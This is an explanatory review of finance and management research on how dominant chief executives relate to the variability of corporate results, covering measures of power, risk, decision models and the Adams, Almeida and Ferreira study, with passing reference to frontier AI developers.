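# Chief executive power and corporate risk-taking: the evidence and what it implies for frontier AI developers

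## What do researchers mean by a powerful chief executive and by corporate risk?

Researchers in finance and management study chief executive power to learn whether a company dominated by one person has more extreme results, good and bad, than one in which several people have to agree. In related work, researchers examine whether that person's character also matters, and especially whether overconfident chief executives take more risk. In *CEO Power*, Ozgen, Mooney and Zhou (2025) reviewed 580 articles and complained that concepts were unclear and that measures varied from one article to the next.

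Most of these studies take the shareholder's point of view. A shareholder who owns stakes in many companies can absorb a bad decision at one of them. But the errors of a chemical plant, a bank or a developer of powerful artificial intelligence can also harm people outside the company, who cannot spread their risk in this way. Evidence on dominant chief executives is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because founders run several of them. However, that evidence consists mainly of share prices and profits, and drawing conclusions about harm from it requires a separate argument.

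### Who decides what in a company

In a large listed company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets his or her pay, approves the largest commitments (such as mergers and new share issues) and can dismiss a chief executive who does badly. Some directors, called insiders, also work for the company as executives; the rest are outside directors. The chief executive runs the company between board meetings, proposes its strategy, divides money and people among its activities and picks the senior executives. The chief executive and these senior executives, such as the heads of finance, operations and research, form the top management team. Each senior executive makes decisions in one area and argues with the others about matters that affect several areas.

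Researchers define a chief executive's power by whether he or she prevails in disagreements. Formal rank is a poor guide to this because the chief executive, though ranked below the board, knows far more about the business and often shapes what the board discusses. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, count a chief executive as powerful if he or she can consistently influence key decisions despite opposition from other executives. The word "consistently" excludes chief executives who win a single argument by luck.

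### Four sources of power

Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so researchers use proxies, which are observable facts that ought to go along with power. Most researchers start from a scheme that the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein published in 1992. He reasoned that managers gain power if they can deal with the uncertainties a company faces, an argument that Ke, Mao and colleagues (2019) set out in detail in *Top Management Team Power in China*. These uncertainties arise both inside the company, among other managers and on the board, and outside it, with customers, suppliers, competitors and government. Finkelstein distinguished four sources of power and tested his measures of them on 1,763 top managers at 102 US firms between 1978 and 1982.

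The table lists the four sources with the proxies later researchers have favoured. The numbers come from *CEO power and corporate strategies* (Brahma and Economou, 2023), which reviewed 131 papers from 1995 to 2023 and counted how many used each proxy.

| Source of power | Where it comes from | Usual proxies (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Formal position in the hierarchy | Chief executive also chairs the board (90); chief executive's share of top executives' pay (33) |
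| Ownership | Shares held, or a link to the founding of the firm | Shareholding (53); founder or founding family (40) |
| Expert | Knowledge of the business and contacts in it | Years in the post (75) |
| Prestige | Standing among other elites | Seats on other companies' boards (16); elite education (14) |

The most common proxy for a chief executive's power is CEO duality, which means that the chief executive also chairs the board and so leads the body that is supposed to supervise them. Researchers usually code it as one or zero. Adams and Almeida's team used a stricter version, in which the chief executive must chair the board and either hold the title of president or work without a separate president or chief operating officer. They reasoned that a separate president is often the heir apparent, whom the chief executive has begun to involve in decisions.

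Shareholding can be a misleading measure of power because a person's percentage of the shares can differ from their percentage of the votes. Dual-class shares give some holders, often founders, more votes per share than others. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, each with ten votes, and the public owns the other 90, each with one vote. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 per cent, and can elect the board alone. A researcher who records only the percentage of shares would count the founder as a 10 per cent owner.

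Tenure is the measure that has moved furthest from Finkelstein's original scheme. He measured expertise by things like the number of functional areas in which a manager had worked. Ke and colleagues do use tenure, but they classify it as seniority, a source of power they say he did not consider. A chief executive with fifteen years in the post may have become an expert, or may have filled the board with allies. He or she may also have stayed because the company did well, in which case good results led to the long tenure, not the reverse.

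Researchers can disagree even about whether a proxy indicates more power or less. Adams and colleagues treat a chief executive who is the only insider on the board as more powerful, because no rival executive has a seat. They point to a survey in which 444 top managers rated colleagues with board seats as more influential than colleagues without. Other scholars, who worry mainly about executives serving themselves, consider such a chief executive weaker, because a board with only one insider is more independent.

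Many researchers combine several proxies into an index. Brahma and Economou found 64 studies that used some form of index, and *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure* uses one with seven variables, including duality, tenure, ownership and founding family. An index depends less on the flaws of any single proxy, but as Ke and Mao's group observe, nobody knows how much weight each source of power deserves. A controlling founder who has let someone else chair the board can get the same score as a hired manager who has only the chair's title and long service.

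Ke's group also checked the scheme against something companies themselves disclose, which is rare. Listed Chinese firms tend to name their executives in the annual report in order of importance. Across 2,553 firms between 2005 and 2013, excluding the chair and chief executive, structural proxies alone explained 44.6 per cent of the variation in rank. Adding the other sources, including three that the researchers thought relevant to China, raised the figure only to 49.5 per cent. Some of this fit is built in, since Chinese rules put directors first on the list and a board seat is one of the structural proxies. When the researchers looked at the two groups separately, the proxies explained 27.1 per cent of the variation among directors and 22.5 per cent among other executives, so they capture some of what insiders recognise as rank but miss most of it.

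### The CEO pay slice

US listed companies must publish what they pay the chief executive and the four other best-paid executives. In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2010) used these figures to measure chief executive power, dividing the chief executive's total pay, including grants of shares and options, by the total for all five. Equal pay would give 20 per cent. In their data, which cover 2,015 firms from 1993 to 2004, the average slice was 35 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. The measure takes a continuous range of values, whereas duality (the chief executive also chairing the board) is only yes or no. It also compares people at the same firm, so a chief executive does not appear powerful merely because the firm pays all its top executives well.

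The slice also hardly overlaps with the older proxies. Duality and being the only executive on the board together explained 0.9 per cent of its variation. Bebchuk and colleagues inferred that the slice captures something the older proxies miss. It is equally plausible that at least one of these measures mostly reflects something other than power.

Researchers disagree about what a large slice means. The chief executive may be unusually able, or the board may want a big prize at the top so that the other executives compete for it. Or the chief executive may have used influence over the board to take more than the job is worth. Bebchuk and his co-authors allow for all three explanations but lean towards the last as at least part of the story, because firms with a high slice also had lower market valuations, worse-received acquisitions and fewer dismissals after poor results. Bugeja, Matolcsy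 and Spiropoulos (2017), in *The CEO pay slice*, reached a different view using US data for 2001 to 2010. They found that new chief executives received about the same slice as their predecessors, and that the slice did not grow with time in office. Both findings are odd if the slice reflects personal power, which a newcomer should have to build up. They also found no relation between the slice and later performance.

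Zagonov and Salganik-Shoshan (2018), in *CEO Pay Slice as a measure of CEO dominance*, object that the measure does not control for how pay is spread among the other executives. In their tests, it was often inaccurate about the chief executive's power. For example, the chief executives of two firms might each get 40 per cent of the top five executives' pay. In one firm, the other four get 15 per cent each. In the other, one deputy gets 36 per cent and the remaining three get 8 per cent each. The slice is the same, but the second chief executive has a near-equal. The measure also works poorly for some founders. A founder who controls the votes but draws a token salary would have a slice close to zero, and so would look like one of the weakest chief executives in the sample.

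### Does the person at the top matter?

A chief executive's power matters only if a company's behaviour depends on who runs it. Some scholars have argued that it mostly does not, because markets and organisations tightly constrain any manager. Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason put forward in 1984, takes the opposing view. In the summary by Hambrick (2016), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, executives see their situation through "their own highly personalized lenses", which differ with experience, values and personality, so understanding a company's strategy requires understanding its strategists. The idea of managerial discretion partly reconciles these views. Discretion is the room for choice that an industry, an organisation and its owners leave to executives, and where there is little of it, the executives' outlook has little effect on results. Hambrick and Abrahamson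 (1995), in *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries*, had a panel of academics rate industries for discretion and found that they differed widely; a panel of securities analysts agreed strongly with the academics. Fast growth and heavy research spending tend to widen discretion, while regulation narrows it. Discretion differs from power, since the head of a utility may face no internal opposition but still have little to decide because a regulator fixes its prices.

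### What counts as risk

In most of this research, risk means the spread of possible results, upwards as well as downwards, rather than the chance that something bad will happen, as in ordinary speech. For example, firm A might earn annual profits of 8.5, 7.5, 9.5, 6.5 and 8 per cent of its assets over five years, while firm B earns 13, 3, 23, −7 and 8 per cent. Both average 8 per cent, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results typically lie from their average, is 1 percentage point for A and 10 for B. A study that compared only average performance would miss this difference.

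An investor with shares in a hundred firms like B, whose bad years fell at different times, would hardly notice the swings. An outsider whom B's mistakes can hurt gets no share of the 23 per cent, so the good years do not make up for the bad ones. A financial loss is also different from harm to others, since Firm A could earn its steady 8 per cent while poisoning a river.

For listed companies the usual measure is the volatility of the share price, meaning the standard deviation of returns over, say, sixty months. Researchers split this total volatility in two with a simple equation:

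*r* = *α* + *β m* + *e*

Here *r* is the return on the company's shares, *m* is the return on the whole market, *β* measures how strongly the shares move with the market, *α* is a constant and *e* is whatever remains. Systematic risk comes from *β m*, and idiosyncratic risk, which is specific to the firm, comes from *e*. The squares of the two volatilities add up to the square of total volatility. If the market's volatility is 15 per cent a year and *β* is 1.2, systematic volatility is 18 per cent; if total volatility is 30 per cent, idiosyncratic volatility is the square root of 30² − 18², or 24 per cent.

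Researchers who study chief executives focus mostly on idiosyncratic risk, because no chief executive moves the whole stock market. But chief executives can affect systematic risk too, since heavy borrowing raises *β*. Share prices also respond to what investors expect, so volatility can rise when investors disagree about a chief executive who has not yet done anything.

Two other measures don't rely entirely on share returns. Return on assets is operating income divided by the book value of the firm's assets, which is the value recorded in its accounts. Tobin's Q is the market value of those assets divided by their book value. Researchers often subtract the industry's median from both measures, as Bebchuk's team did, to avoid crediting a chief executive with a good year for the whole industry. They can then measure how much a firm's figure varies from year to year, or how far it is from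 the figure predicted by the firm's size, industry and other traits. A weakness of both approaches is that managers have some freedom to smooth reported profits.

All of these measures are outcomes, which depend on luck as well as decisions. Many researchers therefore look instead at inputs: research spending relative to sales, long-term debt relative to assets, capital spending, and the number and size of acquisitions. Inputs are closer to what a chief executive chooses, but they are harder to interpret as risk. For instance, buying a company in an unrelated trade can steady the buyer's profits, and researchers commonly record research spending as zero when a firm doesn't report it. Input measures also capture only the risks that cost money to take, so they don't reflect a decision to skip a safety test, which saves money.

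## Why would one person's control make a firm's results more extreme?

The simplest explanation is that one person's errors of judgement are not offset by anyone else's, and it applies even if nobody is greedy, vain or reckless. Senior executives have to decide questions that no analysis can settle, such as whether a new market will grow, and honest, able people answer them differently. If several people have to agree, they usually compromise, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one person decides, the company takes on that person's whole error. Adams and colleagues compare this to an undiversified investment: a company whose chief executive makes the important decisions does not spread its risk of misjudgement, so it is more likely to make both very good decisions and very bad ones.

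Adams and her co-authors expect disagreement to be especially common among top executives, because the problems they face are ambiguous and complex. They borrow a term from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who called a situation "weak" if people's choices in it vary widely and are hard to predict. Their argument doesn't require the chief executive to be overconfident, although Brahma and Economou attribute that view to them.

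### Averaging opinions

In a simple model of this argument, *n* executives must decide how much to spend on a new factory. Each executive's opinion equals the right amount plus an error. The errors average zero and each has variance *s*². Any two errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The final decision is a weighted average of the opinions. The chief executive's opinion has weight *w*, which represents the chief executive's power, and the other *n* − 1 executives share the remaining 1 − *w* equally.

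The variance of a weighted average has two parts. Each opinion contributes its squared weight times *s*², and each pair of opinions contributes twice the product of their weights times *r s*². Call the sum of the squared weights *A*:

*A* = *w*² + (1 − *w*)²/(*n* − 1)

Because the weights add up to one, the doubled products of all the pairs add up to 1 − *A*. The variance of the decision is therefore *s*²[*A* + *r*(1 − *A*)], or, written out in full:

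variance = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²/(*n* − 1))]

The table gives the result for a team of five.

| Chief executive's weight | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Similar errors (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (equal say) | 0.20 *s*² | 0.84 *s*² |
| 0.6 | 0.40 *s*² | 0.88 *s*² |
| 1 (sole control) | 1.00 *s*² | 1.00 *s*² |

If five people's errors are unrelated, the variance is five times as large when the chief executive decides alone as when all five have equal say, and the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large. Most of the increase comes as the chief executive's share of the say rises from 60 to 100 per cent. When four colleagues split the other 40 per cent equally, the variance is 60 per cent lower than under sole control. Adding more colleagues makes much less difference. If the chief executive keeps 60 per cent of the say and has eight colleagues instead of four, the variance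 falls only from 40 to 38 per cent of its level under sole control.

The right-hand column shows that a management team moderates its leader much less when its members think alike. Executives who trained in the same places, read the same reports and owe their jobs to the same person tend to make the same mistakes, and giving them all an equal say then cuts the variance by only 16 per cent. Deference has a similar effect, because a finance director who works out what the boss wants and then argues for it adds no second opinion. A chief executive with a modest *w* who chooses like-minded colleagues can therefore get much the same results as one who decides alone. Proxies such as chairing the board relate to *w* and give researchers almost no information about *r*.

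The chief executive may hold the job because he or she has better judgement than the others, in which case sole control could give less variable results. Suppose the chief executive's typical error is half the size of a colleague's, so that its variance is a quarter of *s*². If the errors are unrelated, sole control gives a variance of 0.25 *s*² and an equal say for all five gives 0.17 *s*², so the company still does better to consult everyone. If the correlation is 0.8, an equal say gives 0.68 *s*², and the company does better to leave the decision to the chief executive.

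The model also doesn't specify whether the extra variance will appear within a company over time or between companies. A chief executive who makes a new error in each decision will cause the company's results to swing from year to year, while one who always spends too much on factories will make the company differ from its rivals, perhaps quite steadily.

### Approving and rejecting projects

Many decisions are yes or no, so executives cannot compromise on something in between. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a 1985 working paper by Sah and Stiglitz, models such decisions with two fallible reviewers who screen a stream of projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, either can launch it alone, as when an inventor rejected by one firm in a market tries another. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, it goes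 ahead with probability *p*² in a hierarchy and *p*(2 − *p*) in a polyarchy.

Suppose that each reviewer passes 80 per cent of sound projects and 30 per cent of unsound ones, and that a sound project earns $1 million and an unsound one loses $1 million. The last two columns show the expected profit from 100 proposals.

| Rule | Sound projects passed | Unsound projects passed | Profit if 50 are sound | Profit if 70 are sound |
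|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | $27.5m | $42.1m |
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | $25.0m | $47.0m |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% | $22.5m | $51.9m |

A dominant chief executive corresponds to the middle row, although the word "hierarchy" might suggest otherwise. Requiring a second approval stops more than two thirds of the unsound projects that this chief executive would approve, but it also stops a fifth of the sound ones.

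In the model, sharing power narrows the spread of results if each person can block a project, but widens it if each can start one. For a single proposal from the even mix, the variance of the profit (in millions of dollars, squared) is 0.29 if both reviewers must approve, 0.49 if one decides and 0.68 if either may approve. Adams and her co-authors have the first kind of sharing in mind. A company whose division heads can all launch products without asking anyone may have erratic results even if its chief executive is weak.

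Real reviewers would also adjust to the rule. Someone who knows that a colleague will check a project again can be more lenient, and Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers who choose their standards to maximise profit are stricter in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy. The 80% and 30% figures would then differ between the rows, so requiring two approvals might not stop more bad projects.

Sah and Stiglitz later turned from projects to appointments. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (1991) assumes that good managers are more likely than bad ones to appoint good managers. Suppose a good manager appoints a good manager 70 per cent of the time and a bad manager does so 30 per cent of the time. In the long run, an average of five in ten managers will be good, whether each manager chooses only their own successor or one boss appoints all ten, including the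 next boss. But the standard deviation is 1.6 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, because a good boss tends to fill the company with good managers and a bad boss with bad ones. This effect can outlast the boss's tenure because the boss also chooses the next one.

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira report that Sah applied the idea to politics, conjecturing that countries' performance should be more volatile under autocrats than in democracies. Almeida and Ferreira published evidence consistent with this in 2002.

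### What happens to the average

None of this shows whether a powerful chief executive makes a company do better or worse on average. In the screening example, requiring two approvals (the hierarchy) is the most profitable rule when half the proposals are sound and the least profitable when 70 per cent are. The ranking reverses at about 57 per cent. The hierarchy and the polyarchy differ only on projects the reviewers disagree about, which make up 32 per cent of sound projects and 42 per cent of unsound ones. The polyarchy accepts these projects and the hierarchy rejects them, so which of the two does better depends on whether disputed projects are profitable on average.

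The sizes of the gains and losses matter as much as the proportion of proposals that are sound. If half the proposals are sound but each unsound one loses $5 million instead of $1 million, the company earns $9.5 million when both reviewers must approve and loses $35 million when one reviewer decides alone. A second approval is most valuable where mistakes cost far more than successes earn.

In the factory example, a wider spread of decisions could similarly lower or raise average profit. It lowers the average if profit falls faster and faster as spending moves away from the right amount in either direction. In that case it also adds little upside, because a lone decision-maker can do no better than choose the right amount. A wider spread raises the average if the company can abandon its failures cheaply and expand its successes. Likewise, centralised control over appointments lowers average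 output if the first few good managers add the most, and raises it if good managers add most when nearly all their colleagues are good too.

Consultation also has drawbacks, including the time committees take (Sah and Stiglitz 1988, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*). Engineers have a theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, but Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that it requires infinitely many parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

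### Does power make people more optimistic?

Power lets chief executives act on their opinions, but many psychologists think it also changes those opinions. In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) reported five studies in which people who felt powerful, or whom the researchers had led to feel powerful, were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. In one study they were more willing to have unprotected sex, and in another they revealed more of their interests to the other side in a negotiation. Optimism about the risks, rather than belief in their own abilities, accounted for the effect. The effect was weaker when powerful people felt responsible.

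This theory predicts something different from the argument about differing opinions. If power only frees chief executives to follow their own judgement, a timid one will make the company too cautious, and companies with powerful chief executives will be found at both extremes of research spending or debt. Those companies will instead take bigger risks on average if power makes chief executives more optimistic.

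The laboratory evidence is extensive but uneven. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes research by Tyler Sabey and colleagues that pooled more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants. The research tested the theory that power turns people's attention towards rewards, while a lack of it makes them watch for threats. Sabey and his colleagues found support for the theory and concluded that power works more through people's feelings than through their thinking. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 results and separated feeling powerful from holding power. People who held power tended to feel powerful, which made them bolder, but holding power also had a direct effect that made them more inhibited. This distinction matters for research on companies because the usual proxies for chief executives'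 power record the positions they hold, not how powerful they feel.

Another difficulty is that most experiments do not give participants any actual power. Often experimenters ask them to write about a time when they had power over someone, which makes it easy to guess the study's purpose and act accordingly. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, compared this method with a real, if small, grant of power. Some of their roughly 1,630 participants wrote such accounts, while others decided how to divide lottery tickets among strangers or watched someone else do so. Of those who wrote accounts and then rated how powerful they felt, 46 per cent later identified the hypothesis, compared with 7 per cent of those in the ticket task who gave no rating.

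Khademi and colleagues then measured risk-taking in three ways. Power raised participants' own ratings of their willingness to take risks by 4 per cent, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). It had no detectable effect in the two tasks with money at stake. In one, participants inflated a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but might burst. In the other, they chose between a sure sum and an even chance of winning $7.

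*The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) did find an effect when choices affected participants' rewards. In an experiment with 388 people, those in a state of power were more optimistic, invested more and chose riskier gambles than a control group or people who lacked power. But they did not perceive the risks differently, which does not fit well with Anderson and Galinsky's explanation. The larger experiment by Khademi's team deserves more weight on whether power changes behaviour, because half of its design gave people real control over something. Still, dividing five lottery tickets is very different from running a company for ten years, and neither experiment can show what lasting power does to a person.

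### Why a secure chief executive might avoid risk

Agency theory, which concerns conflicts of interest between owners and the managers they hire, implies that a powerful chief executive should make a company's results steadier. Chief executives should want less risk than shareholders with stakes in many companies, because their job, their reputation and often much of their wealth are tied to one. A weak chief executive has to go along with the shareholders, but one the board cannot easily dismiss can turn down a risky but worthwhile project and enjoy a quieter life.

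The prediction is uncertain because job security also protects a chief executive who gambles and loses. Which effect is stronger depends on what the person stands to lose. Someone with a guaranteed job and few shares risks little personally by gambling, but a founder whose whole fortune is in the company's shares still has a strong reason to be cautious.

Agency theorists also have reason to expect volatile companies to have weaker chief executives. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn suggested in 1985 that uncertainty makes it easier for managers to serve themselves, because owners find it harder to tell bad luck from bad conduct. Owners of companies in unpredictable businesses would therefore be expected to limit their managers more tightly, for instance by having someone else chair the board. Powerful chief executives would then tend to run less volatile companies, even if their power had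 no effect on results. Adams and colleagues argue that this pattern would make it harder for them to find the positive link they expect between power and variability.

### When groups go further than their members

The averaging argument also depends on groups behaving like averages, which they sometimes do. In 1966, Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach found that group judgements matched the average of their members' earlier judgements, even after they had discussed each question. But the two psychologists had already written about "risky shifts", in which groups appear to make risky choices. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni described a broader tendency they called group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way before a discussion often lean further that way after it. Irving Janis later used the word "groupthink" for groups whose members care so much about agreement that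 they stop voicing doubts.

Adams and her co-authors mention these findings as possible exceptions to their argument, but add that what the psychologists meant by risk was somewhat different from variability in results, so it is unclear whether the exceptions apply to companies. For example, if every management team became bolder after discussion, companies would take more risk on average, but their results would not necessarily differ more from one company to another.

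Polarisation matters most when executives share the chief executive's enthusiasm, which is also when the averaging argument is weakest. Discussion can strengthen a shared leaning, whereas executives with varied views are likely to compromise. In the formula, colleagues who agree completely (*r* = 1) leave the variance where it would be under sole control, and can never increase it. With polarisation they can increase it, because a chief executive with an eager team may approve a gamble that he or she would have rejected alone.

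## Do firms with powerful chief executives have more variable results?

Large US companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results in the 1990s, although the size of the difference depends on how power is measured. The main evidence comes from Adams and colleagues, who studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies. They excluded financial firms and utilities and used data from 1992 to 1999.

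The researchers recorded three yes-or-no measures of power for each company in each year. The chief executive was a founder in 9 per cent of these company-years, was the only executive on the board in 29 per cent, and had concentrated titles, the researchers' stricter version of duality, in 41 per cent. The measures were only weakly correlated. The highest correlation between any two was 0.19, and founders were slightly less likely than other chief executives to have concentrated titles. The researchers counted as a founder anyone who was the main executive when the company began, including the head of a business that a parent company had spun off.

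A simple comparison shows more variable results at companies with powerful chief executives. The researchers added up the three measures of power and compared the top and bottom fifths of companies, 69 in each group. For each company, they calculated the average monthly share return over the eight years, after subtracting the part due to the market. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points in the high-power group and 0.7 in the low-power group, and the high-power group contained both the best and the worst performers. But the two groups might also differ in age, size or industry, and a formal test has to allow for that.

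### How the test works

Adams and her co-authors used a three-step method that H. Glejser published in 1969 for checking whether predictions are less accurate for some cases than for others.

1. Predict each result. For share returns, the prediction is *β* times the market's return that month. If a company's *β* is 1.2 and the market rises 2 per cent, its shares should rise 2.4 per cent.
2. Measure how far the actual result was from the prediction, ignoring the direction. If the shares rose 9.4 per cent, the error is 7 percentage points. If they fell 4.6 per cent, it is also 7.
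3. Run a regression to estimate how the size of the error differs with each measure of power when other traits of the company are held constant:

|*e*| = *a* + *b*₁ × founder + *b*₂ × sole insider + *b*₃ × titles + other traits

Each measure of power equals one or zero, so *b*₁ is the difference in the typical error between companies run by founders and otherwise similar companies. A positive *b*₁ means founders' companies end up further from the prediction, in either direction. The other traits include the company's size, age, debt, industry and number of lines of business, and the chief executive's shareholding and years in the job.

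The researchers repeated the test with return on assets and Tobin's Q, this time including the measures of power in the first step too. Otherwise, if founders' companies earned more on average, that difference would have shown up as greater variability.

A company can have large errors because its results swing from month to month or because they stay well above or below the prediction. The researchers therefore ran a second test, relating the standard deviation of each company's results over the eight years to the same traits. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the people who become powerful are either excellent managers or excellent office politicians. Some of their companies would then do steadily well and others steadily badly, without any one company's results varying more over time.

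Both tests still compare different companies. The researchers could not usefully follow one company as its chief executive gained or lost power, because in about 80 per cent of cases all three measures stayed the same from one year to the next.

### How large the differences were

| Measure of power | Errors in monthly share returns | Volatility of share returns over time | Variability of return on assets over time |
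|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 18.5% larger | about 22% higher | about 40% higher |
| Sole insider on the board | 4.6% larger | no significant difference | about 30% higher |
| Concentrated titles | no significant difference | no significant difference | about 27% higher |

The average error in monthly returns was 6.5 percentage points, and having a founder in charge added 1.2 points, about as much as raising the chief executive's shareholding from zero to 8 per cent. Having a chief executive who was the sole insider added less, about as much as the company being 22 years younger.

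Founder status is the only measure with a significant effect in all the main tests. The three figures for return on assets in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because they are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. In the Glejser test for return on assets, the sole-insider effect had the opposite sign to the one predicted, though it was too small to distinguish from zero. The weak result for titles matters for the rest of the literature because so many researchers use duality to measure power.

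Adams and colleagues' fourth measure was whether the chief executive helped to choose new directors, either by sitting on the board's nominating committee or because the board had no such committee. This was the case in 40 per cent of company-years, and it was unrelated to the variability of any of the results. They suggest this may be because boards leave most decisions to the executives, so a chief executive's power over the other executives matters more than power over the board. That would fit the averaging argument, which concerns the people who take part in decisions. But the measure may also be poor, since many nominating committees consult a chief executive who is not a member.

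### Industries that leave more room for choice

If powerful chief executives make results more variable by acting on their own opinions, the effect should be largest where those opinions can make a difference. Adams and her co-authors tested this with Hambrick and Abrahamson's ratings of managerial discretion. They compared companies in the top 40 per cent of industries by discretion with companies in the bottom 40 per cent. Academics had rated 17 of the industries, and Hambrick and Abrahamson had used the traits of those 17 to estimate ratings for 53 more.

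All three measures of power were associated with larger errors in share returns in high-discretion industries, such as industrial machinery, but none had a detectable effect in low-discretion industries, such as petroleum products. Having a founder in charge added 1.8 percentage points more to the typical monthly error in high-discretion industries than in low-discretion ones. Having the chief executive as the sole insider added 1.3 points more, and concentrated titles added 0.4 points more, though this last difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

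The academics may have rated an industry as high in discretion partly because its companies' results were volatile. Adams and colleagues reply that this would explain why such industries are more volatile, but not why power has more effect in them. The reply is mostly convincing. Where results vary more, any difference between companies will also be larger in percentage points. But the typical error was only 0.6 points larger in the high-discretion industries, too little to explain why power has almost no effect in the others.

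The pattern is less clear in the companies' accounts and valuations. The researchers ran four further tests using return on assets and Tobin's Q, which gave twelve estimates of how much more a chief executive's power matters in high-discretion industries than in others. Only six were significant even at the 10 per cent level.

### Did power cause the variability?

A firm's results could also affect how much power its chief executive has. After several excellent years, a chief executive can persuade the board to grant more control, and a board whose company is in trouble may put one person in charge to speed up decisions. Powerful chief executives would then be common among both the best and the worst performers, even if their power had no effect on results.

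The researchers first tested whether chief executives gained power before or after their companies had extreme returns, meaning returns in the top or bottom 15 per cent of the sample. When a chief executive became the only insider on the board, extreme returns were more likely over the next two years. Extreme returns did not make a chief executive more likely to become the only insider, and if anything made this less likely. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that extreme returns lead to more powerful chief executives, although a board might remove its other executives because it already expects an upheaval, such as a large restructuring.

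However, the timing check is informative only about the sole-insider measure. Sole-insider status changed in 16 per cent of company-years, but concentrated titles changed in only 7 per cent and founder status in 1 per cent, and the researchers found nothing significant for either. The check therefore supports the sole-insider measure, which had the 4.6 per cent effect, but leaves open whether founders cause the much larger differences at their companies.

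For founders, the researchers used instrumental variables. An instrument here is a fact that affects whether a founder is in charge but is not otherwise connected to the company's volatility. One was whether the founder had died before 1992, since a dead founder cannot be chief executive. The other was the number of founders, since a company with more founders is more likely to still have one in charge. They used these facts to predict which companies had founder-CEOs, then estimated how volatility varied with that prediction instead of with actual founder status. This should remove from the estimate any effect of volatility on the founder's chances of staying.

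The estimated effect on the standard deviation of monthly returns rose from 0.021 to 0.089. Adams and her co-authors conclude that reverse causation, if it matters, had made the ordinary regression understate the effect. But the new estimate is hard to believe. The average standard deviation was 0.094, so a founder would nearly double a company's volatility, whereas the ordinary regression implies an increase of about 22 per cent. The new estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.15.

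A more likely reason for the jump is that the instruments are linked to volatility in other ways. Companies whose founders died before 1992 tend to be old, with settled businesses. The researchers controlled for age but assumed that each additional year makes the same difference. A company probably changes more between its fifth and fifteenth years than between its eightieth and ninetieth. The number of founders may also depend on the kind of business, since several engineers might start a computer company together while one person starts a chain of shops. The instruments make it less likely that volatility alone explains the founder result, but they do not reliably measure the size of the effect.

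The sample is also a problem because it includes only companies that were large in 1998. Adams and colleagues argue that this works against their hypothesis, because if powerful chief executives make bigger gambles, more of their companies will have failed before 1998, and the survivors will look steadier than the whole group. That is true of the failures, but selection also affects the successes. A mature company with a hired chief executive could be included because it had been large for decades, whereas many founders' companies had to grow very fast to be included, and fast growth often makes share prices volatile. Selection could therefore have exaggerated the link between founders and volatility as well as hidden part of it.

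### No worse on average

Adams and her co-authors found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average. Companies run by their founders had a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher and a Tobin's Q 0.43 higher, compared with sample averages of 5.4 per cent and 2.0. Companies whose chief executive was the only insider had a lower return on assets but a slightly higher Q, and concentrated titles made no difference to either. The researchers therefore doubt that their measures capture entrenchment, in which a chief executive whom nobody can remove pursues their own interests at shareholders' expense.

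These findings are also a reason not to base rules for companies on isolated cases. If power widens the spread of results in both directions, many corporate disasters and many spectacular successes will involve dominant chief executives, so whether dominance looks good or bad will depend on which group is studied. Sharing out a chief executive's power would make both disasters and spectacular successes rarer.

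The study did not measure overconfidence. Its data cover only titles, board seats, founder status, shareholdings and results. Later researchers often overlook this. For example, *CEO power and firm risk* (Aldawsari, Choudhry and Luo, 2024) cites the study to support the idea that powerful chief executives are more optimistic and therefore take more risk. A board could solve the problem by appointing someone modest if overconfidence were the whole cause, but if differences of opinion are enough, a modest chief executive with sole control will also make the company's results more extreme.

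### Unusual strategies in the computer industry

Adams and colleagues observed who had power and how results varied, but not the decisions that connected the two. Tang, Crossan and Rowe (2011), in *Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance*, examined strategy as that connection. They studied 51 listed US computer companies, each with a single line of business, from 1997 to 2003. They called a chief executive dominant if he or she was very powerful relative to the other top executives. According to Brahma and Economou, Tang and colleagues judged this partly by pay and by how many other executives held senior titles.

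Companies with dominant chief executives tended to have strategies further from the industry norm, and they tended to have either big wins or big losses. Intuitively, an unusual strategy makes extreme results more likely. A computer company that spends its money much as its rivals do will usually prosper and suffer along with them, but one that does something quite different may be the only one to profit from a new market or the only one to miss it.

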